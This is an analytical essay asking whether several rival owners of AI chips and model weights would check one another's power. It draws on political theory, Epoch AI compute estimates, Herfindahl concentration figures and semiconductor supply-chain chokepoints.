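# Whether distributed ownership of frontier AI compute and model weights checks the concentration of power

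## The claim, and what there is to own

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To build and run one, a developer needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both have owners, and some people worry that an owner with enough of both could dominate an industry, an election or, in the worst case, a state. A common answer is that the danger comes from having a single owner, and that having several would be safe.

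Distributed ownership means that several owners divide control of the compute and model weights behind frontier AI, and none of them commands the rest. The claim is that rival owners will each stop the others from using these resources to seize or abuse power.

Counting the owners settles very little. The claim holds only if five things are true of them:

1. They are of similar strength. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips can complain, but it can do little else.
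2. They are independent of one another. A developer that rents its chips from a competitor may not be free to resist that competitor.
3. They can see what the others do. A company can train or run a model inside a private building without outsiders learning much about it.
4. They are willing to act. A rival that profits from the same misconduct has a reason to keep quiet about it, or to copy it.
5. They can act in time. A lawsuit that succeeds after three years is no use against something that took three weeks.

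These conditions are demanding. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about a one in three chance. The first condition can be relaxed slightly, because a small company can restrain a large one if it controls something the large one cannot quickly replace, such as the electricity supply to its chips. The check depends on the power to stop a rival, which in turn depends on exactly what each party owns.

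### Compute and weights

Training a model means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it on chips, which repeatedly make small changes to the model's numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the weights. Running the model also requires chips, which load the weights and use them to compute a response to a user's question.

Chips and weights are very different kinds of property. A chip sits and draws power in one place, and anyone who takes it deprives the previous holder of it. Weights are a file. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, pointed out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that anyone who gets hold of them can copy them at almost no cost and pass them on to friends. A thief who copies the weights therefore becomes a second holder while the first keeps the same capability, and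 no court can be sure of recovering every copy.

A copy is useless without chips, though, and training a new model takes a great many. Howard put the training cost of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at around $100 million, and inferred that large companies and most governments could train their own. That inference is weaker now. Konwinski's 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and describes compute on that scale as increasingly scarce.

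### Forms of control

The word "ownership" covers at least six kinds of control over these assets, and different parties often hold them.

| Form of control | What the holder can do | What the holder may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | Sell them, borrow against them, refuse to renew a lease | Any hold on the building, if someone else runs it |
| Physical control of the data centre | Cut the power or the network within minutes | The right, and often the technical means, to see what the chips are computing |
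| A lease on the chips | Train and run models for the length of the term | Security once the term ends or the landlord breaks the contract |
| Possession of the weights | Copy the model and run it wherever chips are free | The chips |
| The right to modify the weights | Retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals | A copy to work on |
| Access through a paid interface | Send requests and receive answers | Any view of the weights, and any assurance that the service will continue |

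Howard based his argument on the difference between paying for access to a model and possessing it. Someone who has the full model can study its inner workings, retrain it and use it to build the next one, while someone who has only the interface gets whatever the company chooses to serve. Konwinski gives the example of a 2026 Anthropic policy under which the company could silently degrade its product's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Customers could complain but could not turn this off themselves, and Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

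An invented case shows how the different powers work against one another. A landlord called Northgate owns a data centre and its chips. Tern, an AI developer, leases most of the chips and stores the weights of a frontier model there, with a backup elsewhere. A government's interior ministry pays Tern for access to the model through an interface.

Suppose Tern starts using its model to break into competitors' networks. Northgate can switch Tern off in minutes, but it sees only power draw and network traffic, and it gets most of its rent from Tern. The ministry can cancel its contract, which would cost Tern money but wouldn't stop the break-ins. It can also ask for a warrant and send the police, but as part of a government it could do that even if it bought nothing from Tern.

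Suppose instead that Northgate slows Tern's service to favour its own model. Tern can sue. It can also load its backup onto someone else's chips if it can find any, but that may take months.

Or suppose the ministry uses the model to track the government's critics. Tern can refuse service if it looks at the requests and is willing to lose the customer. Northgate cannot tell the ministry's requests from anybody else's, so it can only stop them by shutting Tern down altogether. Tern earns a fee and Northgate earns rent, so quite possibly neither will want to act. The ministry would then get its lists, and the critics own nothing they could turn off to prevent it.

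Each of the three owners or customers discussed here has some power over another, but whether any of them is restrained depends on the episode. Plurality refers only to the number of owners, whereas a check is a rival's ability and willingness to stop, punish or expose an owner's conduct in time to change it. Ten companies that cannot see into one another's data centres are therefore plural but unchecked, while a lone developer with a landlord that monitors it closely faces a check even though ownership is not distributed.

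The critics' position also raises the question of whom the owners answer to. They may answer to one another, for theft or broken contracts, for example, or to the public, most of whom own no chips or model weights. Evidence that owners hold one another accountable is poor evidence that they answer to the public, because two companies can police each other's hacking and still agree on which laws to lobby against.

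### Older versions of the argument

The idea that divided property restrains power is much older than computing. James Harrington argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that a country's form of government follows its distribution of land. If one man owns about three quarters of it, the country is an absolute monarchy. If the nobles own that much, the king has to share power with them. A commonwealth follows only where the whole people hold the land and no small group outweighs them. Land brings military power, he reasoned, because an army "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". Soldiers end up obeying whoever owns the land that feeds them, so a king whose nobles feed the army has to keep his bargains with them.

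Harrington's theory offers only limited reassurance about AI. In his scheme a few large owners can restrain a king, but ordinary people get a commonwealth only through holdings of their own. Where nobles and people each own about half, he expected conflict, because one side would "eat out the other". He also doubted that movable wealth could support power for long, since it is "upon the wing", though he made an exception for trading cities such as Genoa. By that test a data centre is something like land, while weights are more like money because they are easy to move.

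Madison (1788), defending the proposed United States Constitution in *The Federalist 51*, applied similar reasoning to public offices. He wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own, so its members should have little say in who sat in the other branches and should not depend on them for their pay. Each branch also needed the legal means and the personal motive to resist the others, in proportion to the danger. Strength, independence and willingness, three of the five conditions, already appear in this argument. An AI developer that relies on a competitor for its chips or capital would fail Madison's test about pay.

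But Madison treated rivalry between offices as an auxiliary precaution. He thought the primary control on government was its dependence on the people. AI companies face no elections, so rivalry among them has to work without that control. Madison also argued that in a large republic with many interests, a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose. A handful of companies is too few to offer much protection of that kind.

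In the twentieth century, the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman returned the argument to property. In the 1945 condensation of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek held that individuals can decide what to do with their lives only because many people, acting independently, control the means of production. He argued that dividing power also reduces its total amount, and that a millionaire employer has far less hold over a worker than the most junior official who wields the force of the state.

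Friedman (1962) was more exact in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He argued that other sellers protect a buyer from coercion, and other employers protect a worker, because the buyer and the worker can leave. Madison's officials have to resist one another, but Friedman's sellers need not watch one another, so long as the customer can go elsewhere. People who defend distributed ownership of AI tend to treat these two mechanisms as one. The freedom to leave protects Tern's customers from Tern, but it doesn't protect the people the ministry is tracking, because they are not customers.

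Friedman counted effects on third parties among the difficult problems for a free market. He also argued that keeping economic and political power in separate hands lets one offset the other, an argument closer to Madison's. But he conceded that history shows capitalism is necessary but not sufficient for political freedom. Private enterprise dominated the economies of Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia.

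### Who holds which view

OpenAI's founders applied the idea to AI in December 2015, when they announced a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". This wording comes from Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, a copy of the press release that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, posted the same day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted it. The announcement on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) now says "as possible" and omits "safely". The shorter wording may be nearly as old as the company, since it appears in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published six days after the announcement.

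The same essay reproduces part of an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether they would be arming a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. But if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it. His answer is close to a pure statement of the claim, though he assumed that the many would be willing to act and would have time to do so.

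OpenAI's independence was soon disputed. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk's complaint that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google", but that it had become "effectively controlled by Microsoft", by then a major investor. Musk was hostile to OpenAI, and "controlled" is his word. Still, a counterweight depends on others for money and chips, and Amazon's cloud business was among OpenAI's donors from the first day.

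Altman still makes the argument. In February 2026, he called the concentration of advanced AI in one company or nation a long-term risk (Business Today, 2026). On 23 August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026; TechRadar). He also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that fear of this could itself hand AI to a few companies, because frightened people will trade liberty for safety. Wheatley and TechRadar both interpreted this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

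Altman runs OpenAI, one of the few companies he is warning about. OpenAI has released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but Wheatley notes that it keeps its most powerful models closed. Most people get access to OpenAI's models through an interface, which is the form of control that gives its holder the least power to stop anyone.

Howard wanted to go much further. Writing in 2023 against proposals to license the development of frontier models, he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or a model, will do no harm. In his view, a regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore confine the public to a narrow interface while insiders keep the full model. Ambitious people will then steal the weights, train their own models, or work their way into the companies. He expected society to divide into "haves" and "have-nots", with a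 gap wide enough to end in violence. He proposed instead to support open models and trust the well-meaning majority to defend itself with them.

So Howard sees a small group of rival companies as the problem. His own proposal does little about unequal access to compute. A citizen who downloads a model still has no data centre, while a company with a hundred thousand chips can run vastly more copies of it. His proposal also depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack. Cybersecurity gave him a precedent for that, but he admitted that securing laboratory equipment against the makers of a pathogen would be "a big job".

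Konwinski shares Howard's worry about private gatekeepers but takes the risk of misuse more seriously. He wants a research commons, not unconditional openness. It would have public and philanthropic money and enough compute to work at the frontier, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. Such a commons might help considerably with the second and third conditions, since independent researchers could see more of what goes on, but it would help less with the first.

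Others think that wide distribution is dangerous, and Anthropic leans this way. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that neither signed nor backed it. A missing signature is weak evidence of a considered position, but Wheatley reports that Amodei has also pressed for more government regulation, which suggests that he would rather rely on the state than on his competitors.

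In the Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander made a fuller argument against OpenAI's founding plan. He imagined a careful developer who would test a powerful system for years before using it, and a careless one who would not. If the careful developer publishes the work, the careless one can download it and run it without that testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone. Alexander granted that open release makes sense if AI improves slowly and does what its users want, because then the main worry is who controls it. If AI improves very suddenly, or if nobody can control it, dividing it among many owners achieves little, since none of them would control what they own. His argument was about publishing to the whole world, so it has less force against half a dozen companies that keep their best weights private, although two companies would be enough for a race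 between the careful and the careless.

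## Who holds the chips, the running models and the weights

No company or government publishes a full register of AI chips. The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns the chips and, separately, who uses them. Ownership and use can differ widely. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025 but owned almost none of what it used.

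### Owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides each maker's output among the buyers. This division takes a good deal of judgement. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute takes each customer's share of that revenue from financial analysts and checks it against what some buyers spend on buildings and equipment. For example, the analysts' figure for Meta implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's spending had fallen in 2025, which looked wrong during a building boom, so the institute raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to about 13%.

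Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak rate at which an H100, a common Nvidia chip, performs 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 units. The conversion leaves out memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

By this measure, chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (companies that own data centres on the largest scale) held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI has also published a figure of about two-thirds, which is almost certainly out of date. According to its *Changelog* (2026), on 15 April 2026 the institute corrected a double count of about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents, which it had listed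 both as Oracle's and under "Other". Removing the duplicates cuts the world total by about 5%, which raises the five companies' share from about 68% to 71%. The institute doesn't connect the correction with the new figure, but the size and timing fit.

Google is the largest single owner of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, with an uncertainty range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and its estimate of their compute also depends heavily on the mix of older and newer chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that one update of the model raised the estimate of TPU compute by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only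 about 5%, because more advanced chips came in faster than the earlier version had assumed. Microsoft comes next with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's figures for each company. Google would still have about 4.1 million at the bottom of the TPU range, so it probably does rank first, though its exact share is uncertain.

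Chinese companies hold just over 5% through official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The top of that range would raise the Chinese total to about 13%, which is less than Microsoft holds.

The institute acknowledges that it uses the word "own" loosely. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own or part-own the site, and OpenAI appears to have no stake in it. Oracle could stop renting the chips to OpenAI, but Oracle is itself a tenant at the site.

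### Users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) provides the newest estimates of chip use, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
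| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central September estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had estimated in May that these five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's working compute. Chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running by the end of the year. The laboratories' 6.1 million would be 51% of 12 million or 38% of 16 million, so their share was still likely under half, though this is less certain if installation was slow. Much of the rest goes to things like Instagram's recommendation systems, smaller developers and other companies' cloud computing.

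At this level, the rivals look reasonably well matched. OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and its interval overlaps so heavily with Google DeepMind's that outsiders can't be sure which of the two used more. These estimates don't show how far compute translates into a technical lead.

The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its competitor looked. The memo gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, whereas press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending on cloud compute at only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have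 added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the memo may be wrong.

Use of compute may also become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple calculation, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their amount each year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that spending on chips can keep rising so fast, and offers the calculation to illustrate how quickly the two companies could run out of room to grow faster than the world total.

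### Measuring concentration

Economists summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with one owner scores 10,000 and a market with four equal owners scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal owners that would produce that score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The figures below for the five hyperscalers' holdings are rounded from Network World's reporting, and the other two figures come from Epoch AI.

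| Owner | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 | 78.25% | 1,265 |

The index is about 1,265, equivalent to roughly eight equal owners. That leaves out the remaining 22% of chips, which belong to Chinese companies, smaller clouds and others, so the true figure is somewhat higher. On these shares, it would reach only about 1,740 even if a single company held the entire remainder. Ownership of AI chips is therefore not highly concentrated by the usual antitrust standard.

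Some of the seven companies have ties to one another, which that calculation leaves out. An alternative is to group each chip owner with any developer in which it holds a large stake or to which it has dedicated a whole campus. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Oracle supplies it with the Abilene campus, so they form a group with 22.5% of the world's chips. Google and Amazon form another, with 37.5%, because each has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Amazon has also built it a campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Grouping the companies this way raises the index to about 2,065. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX. Adding SpaceXAI's chips to the Anthropic group, using the same 2025 shares, raises the index to about 2,270.

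This second figure is only an illustration, and much of it comes from the rule for grouping companies. Google and Amazon compete hard for cloud customers, and owning shares in the same start-up gives neither any power over the other. Under a looser rule that counts any lease as a link, CoreWeave joins the two groups because it supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta joins as well because it rents from Google. All seven owners then form one group, and the index rises above 6,100. The index can therefore be well below the antitrust threshold when companies are counted separately and above it when they are grouped by fairly plausible ties, but neither grouped figure shows that the industry is close to a monopoly.

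Even an accurate index would be weak evidence of power by itself. Akimitsu cites a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, because a company may win a large share by being efficient. A small share can also understate a company's power. CoreWeave's 4% of the world's chips could matter enormously to a developer that couldn't get computing power anywhere else that month.

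### Upstream of the data centre

The owners all depend on a supply chain that is far more concentrated than they are. Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl index, using data as of July 2026, and found that it rises steeply from finished models back to the machines that make the chips. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Chip design software scores 2,030, with three firms holding 74% of the market. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, scores 4,174, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it.

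The number of suppliers falls almost to one in advanced packaging and lithography. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working chip, so packaging scores 8,100. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, so lithography scores about 10,000. Akimitsu gives no index for fabrication but reports that 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing is in Taiwan.

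The numbers for the markets closest to the customer are the least reliable. The score for frontier models comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, so it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Akimitsu calls it a proxy. The paper also gives one company about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that run models. Epoch AI, however, estimates that Nvidia had sold just over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about two-thirds of all AI compute sold. The gap may exist because Google's TPUs were not for sale until recently and so hardly appear in market shares. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips, but it still needs Broadcom to supply them and a manufacturer to make them.

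A supplier at one of these chokepoints can do more damage by withholding its input than by raising the price. Akimitsu shows that if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is a tiny part of a chip's cost. If its share were 0.1%, doubling its price would make the chip about 0.1% more expensive, but cutting off the supply could stop production. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, showed that it can withhold the metal when it banned exports to the United States in 2024.

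Withholding chips is a clumsy way to restrain an AI company, though. If TSMC stopped making chips for Google, Google could keep running the 5 million H100-equivalents it already has. It would fall behind over the following years as rivals bought newer chips. That might deter a long build-up of power, but it would do nothing about misconduct that takes a few weeks. If TSMC stopped production altogether, Google's rivals would lose their supply too, so no company would be restrained relative to the others.

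The largest companies are also moving into more layers of the AI industry. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who divided the industry into five layers, from hardware to consumer applications. They found that US-listed AI giants expanded from a couple of layers on average in 2000 to three or more in recent years, through acquisitions, partnerships and investments. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix have mostly stayed specialised. A company with its own chips, cloud and models has fewer suppliers that could refuse to serve it, and its competitors may depend on it as a supplier.

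### Landlords, shareholders and states

Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several nominally separate models may run on one cloud or one supplier's chips. The suppliers often build competing models themselves, which ties the leading developers together more closely than sharing a supplier alone would.

| Developer | Who owns its chips | Who holds its weights | Large stakes | Main jurisdiction |
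|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | OpenAI; copies also run on services hosted by Microsoft and Amazon | Microsoft, among others | United States |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 | Anthropic; copies also run on services hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Google and Amazon, among others | United States |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent | United States, and Britain, where it has its headquarters |
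| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with leases from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Meta | Part of Meta | United States |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, with outside investors in its Colossus 2 data centre | SpaceX | Part of SpaceX | United States |
| DeepSeek and similar Chinese developers | Mainly Chinese companies | The developer, and anyone who downloads its open-weight models | Varies by company | China |

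The stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are minority holdings, and their size changes with each funding round. A minority shareholder can profit from a company without voting rights or a board seat, so a stake is better evidence of shared interests than of control.

Model weights are also stored outside the companies that developed them. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Amazon and Microsoft can now each sell access to both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, while Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini. Copies of Claude therefore sit in data centres whose owners sell competing models. Encryption and contracts may well stop a host's engineers from reading the files, but the host can still switch the service off. Epoch AI also notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips that run these services and may be unable to move them to research.

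Google's relationship with Anthropic shows how commercial ties can both help and hinder a check on power. If Anthropic began to misuse its models, Google could withdraw a large part of its compute, a stronger step than any outside critic could take. But Google would lose a major customer and damage its own investment. If Google were the one misusing its models, Anthropic would have to confront a company that supplies its compute, owns part of it and sells its models. Anthropic would then fail Madison's test that a check should depend as little as possible for its pay on those it checks.

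An AI developer that rents chips from several companies depends less on any one of them. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and according to Epoch AI it has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPUs to own directly, with deliveries starting in 2026. This diversification makes it easier for Anthropic to resist Google, but it also makes it harder for Google to restrain Anthropic. Which effect matters more depends on which company is behaving badly.

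Ownership data cannot show whether any of these companies would act. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic may pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. This shows that SpaceX has something Anthropic needs, but it also gives SpaceX a strong reason not to interfere with a good customer. The same holdings are consistent with owners inspecting their customers and cutting off the reckless ones, or with owners taking the money and ignoring what customers do. Determining which is the case would require the termination clauses in the contracts, some idea of what owners can see, and above all a record of what owners did when a rival misbehaved.

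All seven owners in the Herfindahl calculation are American companies, so one government has jurisdiction over them all. Together they hold about 78% of the world's AI compute, and counting them as a single owner gives a score of over 6,100, the same as under the loosest rule for leases. Frontier models are spread more evenly between countries. Akimitsu counted 164 released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. But concentration among developers, measured by country, rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in the first seven months of 2026, though the later figure is based on only 23 models. Counting releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a major one.

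A government can have jurisdiction over a company without fully controlling its chips. American hyperscalers build data centres abroad, and the host government can send police to one whatever its owner's nationality. Epoch AI doesn't track where most of the chips are. Some governments also want their own capacity. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, with customers mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. But private companies generally own these projects and buy the same American-designed chips, whose export Washington can restrict.

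Governments outside the United States have some control over the supply chain, through Dutch lithography, Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and Chinese gallium. This could let one state check another, but it does little to protect people in either country from their own government. If the American government used AI to track its critics, those critics would gain little from having seven corporate owners instead of one, as long as a single order could bind all seven.

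## Political-economy arguments about rival elites and property

A government might hesitate to give such an order if it expected the companies to resist. Political economists have long argued about when wealthy people restrain a ruler, and who else benefits when they do. Much of this work concerns elite competition, meaning rivalry among those who hold wealth, office or force, rather than conflict between them and everyone else. Most of it predates modern AI and deals with landlords, merchants and kings, so its conclusions apply to AI only if its premises hold there too.

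### Owners who fear the ruler

A common explanation of democracy holds that elites grant it when they have little to fear from the votes of the poor. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and democratization*, a book published in 2014, argue that the important fear is the one that newly rich people have of the state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state strong enough to protect property is strong enough to take it, and an autocrat cannot credibly promise never to do so.
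2. Economic growth enriches people outside the ruling group, such as factory owners in a country run by landlords.
3. As these people grow richer, they have more to lose and can better afford a fight.
4. They therefore press for institutions that limit the ruler, who sometimes gives way without a fight.

An earlier paper with almost the same title, Ansell and Samuels's *Inequality and Democratisation*, models this as a game between a landed elite that rules and a bourgeoisie that doesn't. The bourgeoisie rebels if

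p × [(a − d) × Y + V] > c

where Y is its income, a is the share of that income the autocrats take, and d is the tax rate it would set for itself in power. V is the value to it of the public services that the tax would buy, p is its chance of winning, and c is the cost of fighting.

Suppose the bourgeoisie earns 100, the autocrats take 40% of it, and a new government would take 20% and provide services worth 10. Winning a rebellion is then worth 30. If rebelling costs 10 and has a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is 9, so the bourgeoisie does not rebel. If its income doubles and its chance of winning rises to 45%, winning is worth 50 and the expected gain is 22.5, which exceeds the cost. A landed elite that can see this may prefer to share power peacefully. In this version of the game, the rest of the population, which Ansell and Samuels call "politically inert", does nothing.

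In the chapter *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) test the argument on historical data, using the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything). Britain had a Gini of about 0.51 in 1867, when it extended the vote, while China in 1880 was poor and autocratic, with a Gini of only 0.24. Across countries from 1850 to 1993, moving from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of income inequality made an autocracy four to six times more likely to democratise in a given year. A similar increase in rural inequality, a sign that landlords were strong, made it eight to twelve times less likely. They report the same pattern in data reaching back to 1820 and in a broader set of countries from 1955 to 2004.

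This evidence is decent but has gaps. When the earlier paper controlled for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year, neither kind of inequality had a statistically significant effect, though that test also lost a third of the cases. Income inequality is also an indirect measure of what the theory is about, because it rises when an excluded middle class gets rich but can also rise when the ruler's friends get rich.

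The findings also bear more on sharing power among the fairly well-off than on giving it to everyone. Higher income inequality made moves from full autocracy to partial democracy more likely, but it had little effect on moves straight to full democracy. In *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, a University of Oxford interview about the book, Ansell said that almost everyone who drives a change of regime is relatively wealthy. He thought the poor still gain a good deal, because autocracies have long exploited them through tribute and salt taxes. But he added that much public spending under democracy, especially in developing countries, reaches the upper middle classes first.

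AI companies fit the second and third premises quite well. They have become rich quickly, and a government could seize their data centres or demand their weights, so they have reason to want courts that can stop it. How much this helps other people depends on which limits the companies ask for. A rule that officials need a warrant to search anybody's data would also protect the government's critics, while a promise never to nationalise a data centre would protect only its owner. A company with good lobbyists may find the promise easier to get than the rule.

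Ansell also pointed out that people who can move their wealth abroad have less reason to fight for limits on an autocrat at home, though their mobility leaves the autocrat less to take. A data-centre landlord cannot move its property abroad, so it may oppose seizure more stubbornly than a developer that can send its model weights overseas.

### Privileges shared among the powerful

North, Wallis and Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* that most societies have kept the peace among powerful people who could use violence by giving them privileges, such as a monopoly on trading salt, that lose their value if fighting breaks out. Suppose two lords each earn 100 a year from their monopolies, and a war would destroy half of their combined income. The winner would end up with the 100 he already had and the loser with nothing, so neither has a reason to attack. But a salt monopoly that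 anyone can join is worth nothing, so the arrangement depends on keeping other people out.

A chapter of the same book, North, Wallis and Weingast's *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders* (2009), describes this transition in two steps. Members of the ruling coalition first begin to deal with one another under impersonal rules, so a right belongs to whoever holds a certain office or share rather than to a particular lord. Later they extend those rules to the larger population. The first step makes the second easier, because a court that already hears claims from any shareholder can hear them from a thousand more without much change. The chapter's "doorstep conditions" for the second step are law that binds elites, organisations that outlive their founders, and political control over all the armed forces.

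North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, count only a handful of countries that have completed the transition to open access since the Second World War. Cox, North and Weingast (2019), in *The Violence Trap*, suggest this is because opening access is usually feasible only when an economy is already specialised and integrated, but an economy seldom becomes so without opening access. If AI lets a company produce most of what it needs for itself, it could make the economy less integrated in this sense, and the company would lose less by breaking with outsiders.

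Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, expects the relationship between AI companies and the American government to look much like a system of privileges. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), he predicts that the government will exempt the companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and limit the number of competitors. It would do so partly because competition erodes the profits that pay for investment, and partly to stay ahead of China. He already sees the government picking winners in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture announced at the White House in January 2025.

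The favoured companies might behave with some restraint, because they would have something to lose if they attacked one another or defied the government. Everyone else would face closed markets and higher prices, and the theory does not specify when the rules would widen to include them.

### Concessions under threat

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolution from below. Poor relief might have been cheaper, but protest movements are often strong only briefly, during a war or a slump, and elites can cancel the relief once the movement weakens. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. The vote is harder to take back, and it gives the poor some control over future taxes.

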